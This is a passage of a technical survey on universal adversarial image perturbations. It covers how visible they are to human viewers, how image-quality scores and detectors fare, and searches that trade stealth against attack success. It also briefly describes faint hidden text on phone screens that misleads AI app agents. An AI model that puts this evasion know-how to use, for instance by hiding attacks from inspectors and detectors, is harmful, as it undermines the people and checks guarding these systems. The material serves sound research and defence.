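The students also knew what they were looking for, and nine in ten pairs in the side-by-side condition were different. In routine inspection, almost every image is clean, and people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. An inspector who isn't expecting perturbations would therefore probably have a lower hit rate than the students.

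The students had no time limit but worked fast. They took a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs, or under five seconds a pair, and 66 seconds for 20 single images with examples. Even so, this is more time than routine work would allow. At 3.3 seconds each, 10,000 images would take more than nine hours, and an inspector's attention would presumably fade long before the end.

If the roughly 10,000 judgements per condition were divided evenly over the 23 settings, each attack would have about 400. The sampling error would then be about 2.5 points, small enough to trust the large differences between attacks. For one attack on one collection, it would be about 6 points, so small differences at that level are unreliable.

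Liu and colleagues also tried to recruit workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but gave up. They paid 50 cents for each of 200 questionnaires and included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones as checks. The workers said the images were different in about half of the pairs of each kind, so they were apparently answering at random. Careless answers like these could make any perturbation seem hard to detect.

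*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images with human participants, uses six attention checks: three obviously altered pictures and three instructions to choose a particular answer. Participants rate how modified each of 106 images looks, instead of answering yes or no.

A laboratory test gives more control but is less realistic. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) tested six attacks, none of them universal, on 18 people whose eyesight had been checked, in a room with controlled lighting and mid-grey walls. The viewers sat at about seven times the height of the picture, so each pixel covered about 0.027 degrees, close to the 0.030 that Deng and Karam assumed. But the viewers knew that the altered image was always on the right, so they were rating how visible a known change was, which is a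 different task from finding one.

### A universal pattern on faces

Later tests with people mostly use image-specific noise, but research on protecting photographs provides an exception. *CMUA-Watermark* (2021) presents a universal perturbation that people could add to their own portraits so that deepfake software produces a visibly spoiled result. Although this pattern is used for defense, it still has to be unobtrusive, or people would not want it on their photographs.

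*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included a version of this pattern in a test with 72 people aged 20 to 50, who all used a 27-inch iMac in the same room. After practising on four images, two of them with obvious noise, each person saw 100 portraits for two seconds apiece and had ten seconds to rate each one. A quarter of the portraits were untouched, and viewers had no originals to compare with the altered ones. Ratings ran from 1 (certain that there is no artefact) to 5 (strong artefacts over the whole area).

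The universal pattern had a maximum norm of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 grey levels. After looking for two seconds, viewers gave it a 4 or 5 in 61.1% of ratings, compared with 7.4% for untouched portraits. A score of 2 or 3 also means that the viewer saw something, so the share who noticed the pattern was probably higher than 61.1%.

A competing attack with the same budget, which computes new noise for each portrait, received a 4 or 5 in 74.1% of ratings. The universal pattern was less conspicuous, at least in this comparison. Lyu and colleagues' method, which limits the noise to 5 levels and also changes the lighting, received a 4 or 5 in 34.5% of ratings.

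The result may not apply to other universal perturbations, because portraits contain large areas of smooth skin, where noise shows easily. Lyu and colleagues also recomputed the pattern against face-swapping software and added a processing step to help it work on unfamiliar models, so their viewers did not see the 2021 pattern itself.

By contrast, volunteers in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* rated nearly all CIFAR-10 images with a universal perturbation of up to 16 levels as normal. These volunteers saw different pictures and answered a different question. A viewer may well see artefacts in a tiny, blurry picture without calling it abnormal.

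### Budgets of 4 to 16 on recent attacks

Tests of image-specific noise since 2025 cover a wider range of budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test in which volunteers saw a portrait beside its altered copy and had to pick the altered one, with 30 pairs for each budget. At a budget of 4 levels the volunteers did no better than chance, and at 16 they were right 88.3% of the time. If they guessed whenever they saw no difference, they saw the noise in about 77% of pairs at 16 levels.

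People do much worse with single images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against vision-language models, viewers tried to tell 25 altered images from 25 clean ones. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at 8. They also wrongly flagged more clean images at the smaller budget, which suggests they were guessing more.

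The same paper compares four attacks at a budget of 16. Ten people viewed 40 images, were told that exactly half had been altered, and chose the 20 that seemed most altered. All 40 had been altered, so the average selection rate had to be 50%, whatever the viewers could see. They chose 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack and roughly 30% of those from two others. These percentages show which attacks produce more conspicuous noise, but not how often people can detect it.

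Perturbations with equal budgets can differ in visibility, but researchers still tend to infer invisibility from the budget or a similarity score. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) test universal attacks on vision-language models at 16 levels and call this type of perturbation imperceptible. *LAMP* uses 12 levels "for imperceptibility" and supports the choice with a software-computed score. The human tests suggest that many people would notice noise of this strength if they knew to look for it, especially on a plain background or beside the original.

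### What people see when nobody warns them

All these viewers knew that some images might be altered, and some were also shown examples first. A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) began by showing people a clean image and a heavily altered one with a budget of 8, then an example with a change of just one level. Such training makes sense for measuring what the eye can detect, but the results are weak evidence of what people notice in everyday use.

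*AUV-Fusion* (2025), which describes an attack on shopping recommendations, tested people under conditions somewhat closer to everyday use. It showed 100 volunteers pairs of product pictures for five seconds each, to match the time shoppers typically spend on a product. But shoppers don't normally see the original picture beside the altered one, and they aren't looking for changes.

The best evidence on whether people notice perturbations without being prompted comes from a different kind of perturbation. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) tests faint text at the top of a phone screen, meant to mislead AI agents that operate apps. The researchers showed screenshots to 186 people. At first sight, 88.7% reported nothing abnormal, and the rest mentioned other things, such as a missing back button, but not the text.

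The researchers then told them where to look. 37.1% still could not see the text, and 21.5% could see it only by zooming in or raising the brightness. The other 41% or so could see it without either aid, although none of them had noticed it before. Nine other people used the app on their own phones, and none of them noticed the text until they were told about it. Two could then see it faintly.

A universal perturbation covers the whole picture, so viewers don't need to look in the right place and may notice it unprompted more often. But the gap between zero and 41% came from attention alone, so the hit rates of people searching for attacks should be treated as an upper estimate for people who are not.

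### When people and software disagree

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested the same attacks on people and on a classifier. They showed 127 people single images and asked how altered each one looked, and they trained a support vector machine to recognise each attack from its cosine coefficients. The attacks were image-specific, with a budget of about 25 levels.

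Both people and the software easily detected the Square Attack, which overlays large squares; the software caught 91% of its images. For the other two established attacks, people and the software differed. SimBA, which changes individual pixels, looked altered to people, but the software caught only 26% of its images. SimBA-DCT, which adds mainly coarse waves, was much less visible to people, but the software caught 47% of its images with no false alarms.

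This is the reverse of the predicted conflict between human and machine visibility. But the prediction is for patterns of equal strength, and these two attacks may have differed in strength despite their equal budgets. SimBA-DCT also confines its changes to one corner of the spectrum, and a detector trained on that attack can learn to detect changes there. The hit rates are also imprecise, since they come from only 150 images per attack. The comparison does not refute the prediction, but it shows that a pattern's frequency alone is not enough to tell whether a human or a machine will detect it.

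## Measuring stealth against attack success

Papers that propose attacks usually report how often the attack works and include an image-quality score as evidence that people won't notice the changes. *AMGAA* (2026), a paper on attacks against vision transformers, averages two such scores over 200,000 altered images per method. Computing these scores is much faster and cheaper than using a panel of viewers. Their usefulness depends on how closely they match what viewers see, which varies a lot with the attack and the viewing conditions.

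### Three image-quality scores

The peak signal-to-noise ratio expresses the size of a change on a logarithmic scale. If r is the root-mean-square change in grey levels, the ratio in decibels is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀( 255 / r )

A higher ratio means a smaller change, and doubling the change lowers the ratio by 6 decibels. A pattern at the Euclidean bound of 2,000 has an r of 5.2, which gives 33.8 decibels. Changing every value by 10 gives 28.1 decibels, the lowest ratio possible when the maximum norm is limited to 10.

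A universal perturbation has nearly the same ratio on every photograph, because only clipping changes r. A clear sky and a forest therefore get nearly the same score, although viewers notice noise much more easily in the sky.

Structural similarity (SSIM) takes the photograph into account. It compares the clean image x with the altered image y in small windows, using each window's mean μ and variance σ², and the covariance σₓᵧ between the two versions:

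SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ( (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) )

For pixel values from 0 to 255, the constants are normally C₁ = 6.5 and C₂ = 58.5. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

Suppose a pattern with an r of 5.2 leaves a window's mean unchanged and is unrelated to the texture there. The brightness terms then cancel, leaving

SSIM = (2σₓ² + 58.5) / (2σₓ² + 27 + 58.5)

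The score is 0.71 in a sky where pixel values have a standard deviation of 2 and 0.99 in foliage where the standard deviation is 30, even though the signal-to-noise ratio is 33.8 decibels in both.

The learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) feeds both images into a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses. It normalises the responses at several layers, squares the differences, weights them and averages them over the image, then sums the results across layers. Identical images have a distance of 0. *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* describes LPIPS as closer to human perception than the other two scores. But adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb a network's responses, so the distance could be large for a change that people would overlook. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare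 adversarial attacks?*, tested whether LPIPS could put attacks with different kinds of size limit on a common scale and concluded that it could not.

### How well the scores predict what viewers notice

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues compared 24 scores with viewers' questionnaire answers. The table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation for five of these scores. A value of 1 would mean that the score ordered the attacks exactly as the viewers did.

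| Score | All attacks, beside the original | All attacks, with clean examples | All attacks, without examples | Noise attacks only, with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Structural similarity | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Learned perceptual distance | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Maximum norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

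All five scores measure how far a picture is from its original, so they work best when the viewer also has the original. The Instagram filter has the lowest signal-to-noise ratio of any attack in the study, 12.6 decibels, yet viewers flagged only about a third of the filtered pictures when they were shown without the originals.

For noise attacks, the correlations are strong even without the original, except the one for the maximum norm. Six of the twelve attacks in this group used the same budget of 8, so their maximum norms were almost identical and could not explain why viewers noticed some more than others. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a slightly higher maximum norm than these six, but viewers rarely noticed it.

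Twelve attacks are too few to rank the other scores. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.81 could easily be due to chance.

*Hide and Seek* also concludes that a mean absolute change of 5 to 8 levels is too strong to go unnoticed. Some standard universal perturbations fall within this range. The average maximum-norm patterns that Akhtar and colleagues computed for CaffeNet and VGG-F have a mean squared change of about 54. Since no value changes by more than 10, the mean absolute change is at least 5.4. It is at most 7.3, the root-mean-square change.

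Averaging the ratio over many images can make an image-specific attack look stealthier than it is. DeepFool, which seeks a small change for each image, has an average ratio of 41.0 decibels in the study, but its average squared change corresponds to only 34.2 decibels. A few heavily altered images raise the average squared change a lot but barely lower the average ratio. The averaging method hardly affects the result for a universal perturbation, which makes nearly the same change to every image.

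### Human ratings of 10,586 image pairs

In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings to train a stealth score specifically for adversarial images. They started with 400 photographs, each 512 by 512 pixels, chosen to range from plain walls and skies to grass and fur. They ran 12 attacks on the Inception-v3 classifier at various strengths and kept the 10,586 altered images that changed its classification.

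Sixty people aged 22 to 30 rated the images in a laboratory, with 15 people rating each image. They sat at a distance of four times the picture's height, so each pixel covered about 0.028 degrees of visual angle, close to the value in Deng and Karam's vision model. The original was always on the left and the altered copy on the right.

The older five-grade rating scale, which Fezza and colleagues used in 2019, puts all invisible changes into one grade. Liu, Zhou and colleagues divided that grade with a two-step procedure. Viewers first looked at the pair of images for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they rated how annoying it was; if not, they opened a grey map of the differences and magnified it until something appeared.

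| What the viewer reports | Score |
|---|---|
| A very annoying difference | 0 to 0.2 |
| An annoying difference | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| A slightly annoying difference | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A visible difference that is not annoying | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Nothing until the map is magnified 5, 10, 15 or 20 times | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95 |
| Nothing even at 20 times | 1 |

Scores below 0.8 reflect what people see in the picture, while scores of 0.8 and above reflect how strong the change is on a map that ordinary viewers wouldn't have. The higher scores are useful for comparing attacks but add little information about visibility.

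Each image's final score is the mean of its ratings after outliers are removed. The paper uses an odd rule for outliers, rejecting any rating outside the 95% confidence interval of the mean, which for 15 viewers extends only about half a standard deviation either way. If ratings follow a bell curve, this discards about 61% of them. The mean may hardly change, since the rule removes ratings on both sides, but the remaining ratings would make the viewers appear to agree more than they did.

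Most of the images that scored at least 0.8 came from either the Carlini–Wagner attack or one-step noise with a budget of 0.005. That budget is about 1.3 grey levels, far below the 10 usually allowed for universal perturbations.

### A worse signal-to-noise ratio but a better human score

Liu, Zhou and colleagues give an example of two altered copies of the same picture whose signal-to-noise ratios conflict with the viewers' judgments. The root-mean-square changes below are calculated from those ratios.

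| Attack | Signal-to-noise ratio | Root-mean-square change | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step noise, budget of about 10 levels | 28.35 dB | 9.8 levels | 0.33 |
| Universal attack | 27.36 dB | 10.9 levels | 0.58 |

The universal perturbation had about 26% more energy than the noise, but viewers rated it only slightly annoying, while they rated the noise annoying.

This is weak evidence about universal perturbations, because the universal attack in the example moves pixels by small distances, bending every image in the same way, instead of adding a pattern. Such movement can produce large pixel differences without looking strange. If a vertical edge between areas of value 50 and 200 shifts by one pixel in a 512-pixel-wide picture, one column changes by 150 levels. That lowers the ratio to 31.7 decibels, worse than a full pattern at the Euclidean bound of 2,000, though few viewers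 would notice the shift. The example therefore shows that the ratio overstates how visible bending is, but it doesn't show that a universal texture is less visible than image-specific noise of the same size.

The collection includes universal patterns that are added to images, made by the generator network from *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* and by a second mode of the bending attack. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report no average human score for them, but they published the images and ratings, so other researchers could calculate one.

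Such an average would cover only successful attacks, because the team removed every image whose label did not change. This could make a universal perturbation seem more visible than it is across all images. The perturbation is least likely to change the label of a busy image and is also hardest to see in one, so removing the failed attacks would remove many busy images.

### A score trained on the ratings

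The team's trained score combines a vision transformer's features, which represent the whole picture, with a convolutional network's features, which capture local detail. It computes the difference between the clean and altered features, giving more weight to areas where the change is strong or the original content is important. It then scores each small area and takes a weighted average.

The table compares several scores with human ratings on photographs that played no part in the training. AHIQ is an existing image-quality network.

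| Score | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New trained score | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| AHIQ, retrained on these ratings | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| Structural similarity | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| Maximum norm | 0.292 | 0.657 |
| AHIQ, not retrained | 0.453 | 0.457 |

Training on the adversarial ratings helps more than the new design does, since retraining AHIQ on them raises it from near the bottom of the table almost to the top. When the team instead trained its own score on ordinary distortions such as blur and compression, the score's correlation with the adversarial ratings was 0.87, slightly below that of the simple signal-to-noise ratio.

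The maximum norm does much better here than it did for noise attacks in *Hide and Seek*, probably because the attacks here had many different budgets, from about 1 to 20 levels for one-step noise alone. The maximum norm can distinguish a budget of 2 from a budget of 20, but not two patterns that both have a budget of 10.

The figure of 0.98 is probably too optimistic for a new attack, because the training and test sets use different photographs but the same 12 attacks. The score is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it. A further perturbation of about 1.3 levels raised its ratings by an average of 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the original noise. The team therefore recommends using the score to judge finished images, not as a target during the search.

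### Ways to report success and stealth together

A good stealth score means little for an attack that rarely works. *The strength of Nesterov's accelerated gradient in boosting transferability* (2025) notes that a standard attack had slightly better imperceptibility scores than the paper's own method, perhaps only because the standard attack was weaker. A fair comparison has to hold either stealth or attack success constant, or report both for the same images.

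| What stays fixed | What the researcher reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Fooling rate | Patterns with equal budgets can differ in visibility |
| Fooling rate | Smallest size that achieves it | Size is only a rough guide to stealth |
| Share of viewers who notice | Fooling rate | Every pattern needs a new test with people |
| Detector's false alarm rate | Fooling rate and hit rate | The result applies to one detector |
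| Detector's false alarm rate | Share of images that fool the model and escape detection | A low share doesn't show which aim failed |
| Nothing | Curve of the best trade-offs | The search must find many patterns |

Most research on universal perturbations fixes a limit on the perturbation's size. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Alternating Loss Functions* (Şen, 2022) instead fixes the fooling rate at 95% and makes the perturbation as small as possible. The search strengthens the perturbation while the fooling rate is below the target and shrinks it while the rate is above.

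Şen then tested two other methods at the same size limits on five networks, including a vision transformer. At the Euclidean norms that Şen's method needed to fool 95% of images, the older universal method fooled 30% to 50% and the stronger one fooled 50% to 93%. Under the maximum norm, the stronger one fooled at least 99% at the size where Şen's method fooled 95% to 100%. Which method looked better thus depended on the norm, so "the smallest pattern" is not a neutral measure of stealth.

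The most direct way to compare attacks at equal stealth to human viewers would be to fix the share of viewers who notice the pattern. A researcher would strengthen or weaken each pattern until, say, 20% of viewers flagged it at a given false alarm rate, then measure the fooling rate. A shared test protocol such as SCOOTER (Fazlija et al., 2025) would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

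### Why multiplying the two rates can mislead

An attacker facing a detector cares most about the joint rate J, the share of perturbed images that both change the classifier's answer and escape detection. J equals the fooling rate F multiplied by the miss rate M (100% minus the hit rate) only if fooling and detection are independent.

Suppose that a pattern fools the classifier on 80 of 100 images and a detector flags 70. Multiplication gives 80% × 30% = 24%, but the same two rates are compatible with very different outcomes:

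| How detection relates to fooling | Fooled, missed | Fooled, flagged | Not fooled, missed | Not fooled, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags mainly images that fool the model | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| The two are independent | 24 | 56 | 6 | 14 |
| The detector misses mainly images that fool the model | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The attacker's real success rate is three times as high in the last row as in the first. In general, the two rates only confine J to a range:

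F + M − 100% ≤ J ≤ the smaller of F and M

For TwinNet on GoogLeNet, with a fooling rate of 78.9% and a hit rate of 73.3%, the share of perturbed images that both fool the classifier and escape detection (J) could be between 5.6% and 26.7%. Multiplying the fooling rate by the 26.7% miss rate gives 21.1%, but this assumes that fooling and detection are independent.

The value is probably below the product. Akhtar and colleagues' detector seemed to miss the pattern mostly on images where the pattern did no harm, as in the first row of the table. Human viewers may do the same, since a pattern on a plain picture is both more likely to fool the classifier and easier to see. Researchers can settle this by recording both outcomes for every image and publishing the four counts, with the detection threshold set on clean images.

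An attacker who knows the detector can optimise for both fooling the classifier and evading detection. *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection* (2026) tests its detector against an attack that does this for each image, with a maximum norm of 8. The attack minimises the classifier's margin for the correct answer plus λ times the detector's response, where λ weights evasion. A joint rate measured with an attacker who ignores the detector can therefore be much too low.

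### When perturbed images are rare

The joint rate leaves out false alarms, which already far outnumbered true ones in the earlier examples with one perturbed image in 100.

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 6%, about the level of TwinNet, and one image in 1,000 carries a perturbation. Of 100,000 images, 100 are perturbed and 99,900 are clean.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
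|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 75 | 25 |
| Clean | 5,994 | 93,906 |

Only 75 of the 6,069 alarms (1.2%) are real, so the operator would have to examine about 80 false alarms for every real one.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the alarms real, but the detector then misses many more perturbed images. If the hit rate stayed at 75%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.075% for half the alarms to be real. In the Gaussian model, a threshold that strict would reduce this detector's hit rate to 17%, and fewer than one in five alarms would be real.

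Averaging the flagged images would not expose the pattern either. With 75 perturbed images among 6,069, a change of 10 levels shrinks to 0.12 levels in the average. If pixel values vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 60, the average still varies by about 0.77 levels at each pixel, which would hide the pattern.

### Searches that weigh stealth against success

An attacker can look for a range of trade-offs between stealth and attack success instead of setting a fixed budget. A pattern is on the Pareto front, the curve of best trade-offs, if no other pattern is at least as good on both and better on one. For example, a pattern with a fooling rate of 70% and a hit rate of 55% is not on the curve if another has a fooling rate of 75% and a hit rate of 40%.

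Evolutionary algorithms are a common tool for this. They keep a population of candidates, combine and randomly alter them, and select the better ones for the next round. They need only the model's outputs, whereas most attacks on the models that universal perturbations usually target use gradients.

*Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Baia, Milani and Poggioni, 2021) includes a detector in such a search. The attack applies one fixed sequence of photo filters to every image. An outer algorithm chooses the filters and an inner one adjusts their strength. The search rewards wrong answers and penalises both detection and visible damage, which it estimates with a network trained to reconstruct clean images.

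The search used 200 CIFAR-10 images, and the result was tested on 9,800 others. The detector was feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's outputs for an image and for simplified copies of it.

| Number of filters | Success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 78.6% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 79.5% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 79.2% | 1.2% |

The paper defines the detection rate as a share of all perturbed images but later discusses it as a share of the successful ones. The ambiguity hardly matters here because detection is rare. For five filters, the joint rate is between 69.4% and 71.9% under either definition.

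The low detection rates are weaker evidence of stealth than they appear. Baia and colleagues tested only feature squeezing, the detector that the search had learned to evade, and they do not report its false alarm rate in this experiment. If it flagged 5% of clean images, it would have flagged the filtered images less often than real photographs. Some of the filtered images were dull or grainy in a way that the image-quality network missed, and no viewers rated them. A sequence of filters is also quite different from an added pattern, which might be harder for a search to hide.

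Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, used an evolutionary search for an added pattern and treated small size as the measure of stealth. Each candidate's fitness is

Γ(Δ) − λ max( 0, ‖Δ‖ − ε )

where Γ is the share of images misclassified with pattern Δ, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding the size limit ε. The limit starts at 85 and tightens to 35 over 64 rounds, so early candidates can be large and later ones must shrink. Wang and colleagues also stopped carrying the best candidates over unchanged, because a large early pattern had otherwise stayed on top and blocked smaller ones.

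They computed the pattern on GoogLeNet and tested it on three networks:

| Network | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 81.1% | 58.2% |

An evolutionary method from 2024 reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% with a mean squared change of 394, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.2 decibels. The new pattern's mean squared change was below 50, or at least 31.1 decibels. This is a large improvement, but it only makes the pattern about as small as ordinary universal perturbations. The new pattern is also less effective than those from the 2016 search because the evolutionary search does not use gradients. It cut GoogLeNet's accuracy by about two fifths, while the 2016 patterns cut accuracy by roughly three quarters at a similar size.

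Wang and colleagues also say that the pattern became more effective as it shrank, citing a rise in misclassification from 51.6% to 54.7% between the first and last rounds. On a batch of 64 images, that is a difference of two images, and the search changed the batch every four rounds. They infer that the pattern is less perceptible from its size, but did not test this on viewers or detectors.

A simpler approach adds the two aims together with fixed weights. *Population-based variance-reduced evolution over stochastic landscapes* (2025) does this for a universal perturbation by adding a penalty for its squared size to the attack loss. Some good compromises may not be found with any choice of weights. Suppose three patterns have fooling rates of 90%, 50% and 20%, and escape detection on 20%, 50% and 90% of images. All three are on the curve of best trade-offs, but no weighting selects the middle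 one. If the weights sum to 1, it always scores 50, while at least one of the others scores 55 or more. Setting a limit on one aim and maximising the other avoids this problem.

### Attacking only some classes

An operator may discover an attack without examining any images because the classifier suddenly makes many mistakes. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) designed universal perturbations to avoid this. The attacker adds the perturbation to every image, but it is meant to cause errors only on images from chosen classes.

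A pattern computed only from images of the chosen classes also harms accuracy on the others. On CIFAR-100, a pattern computed from five classes lowered accuracy by 63.2 points on those classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95. The team therefore drew half of each training batch from the chosen classes and half from the rest, rewarding errors on the first half and correct answers on the second. The resulting pattern lowered accuracy by 48.8 points on the chosen classes and 17.3 points on the rest, making the attack more selective but less effective on its targets.

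| Images and network | Chosen classes | Loss of accuracy, chosen classes | Loss of accuracy, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | First five of ten | 81.5 points | 10.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | Large natural outdoor scenes | 70.8 points | 13.1 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Aircraft | 78.7 points | 16.1 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Frogs | 48.0 points | 17.2 points |
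| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Space objects | 20.0 points | 18.5 points |

The result depends heavily on the classes, and for space objects the pattern was hardly selective. Patterns are also less selective on other networks. The aircraft pattern for ResNet-152 lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 54.7 points on aircraft and 25.4 points on everything else.

Such an attack is more covert than an ordinary universal perturbation, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but the remaining damage is easy to measure. The aircraft group contains only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the fall in overall accuracy, about 16.3 points (from 78% to 62%), is close to the 16.1-point loss on the other classes. With 100 labelled test images, measured accuracy would vary by about 4 points by chance, so a fall of this size would usually stand out. An operator without labelled images would find it harder to notice.

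Selectivity is most useful to an attacker who can't choose which images to alter, such as one who has put a transparent sticker on a camera lens. An attacker who can choose could leave images of the other classes unaltered. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes patterns computed for a single tissue type in medical images. On new images of that tissue, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 29.8%, with little effect on other types. A pattern for all tissue types reduced accuracy on new images further, to 12.3%. The single-tissue pattern had overfitted its training images, reducing accuracy on those to 1.4%.

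*Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, 2020) narrows the attack to one source class. The manuscript *Optimizing stealthiness in universal adversarial perturbations via class-selective and perceptual similarity metrics* proposes combining class selection with a perceptual similarity score. Its abstract claims better stealth and effectiveness but gives no numbers, and the journal's page was still inviting reviewers.

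None of this hides the pattern in the images themselves. Every picture still carries it, including those the classifier labels correctly, so a detector that analyses pixels has just as many chances to find it. The ImageNet patterns in *CD-UAP* also had a maximum norm of 15, well above the usual 10, which should make them easier to see. Checking accuracy separately for each class would also expose the attack. Of 20 labelled aircraft pictures, ResNet-152 should classify about 17 correctly without the pattern and only one or two with it.
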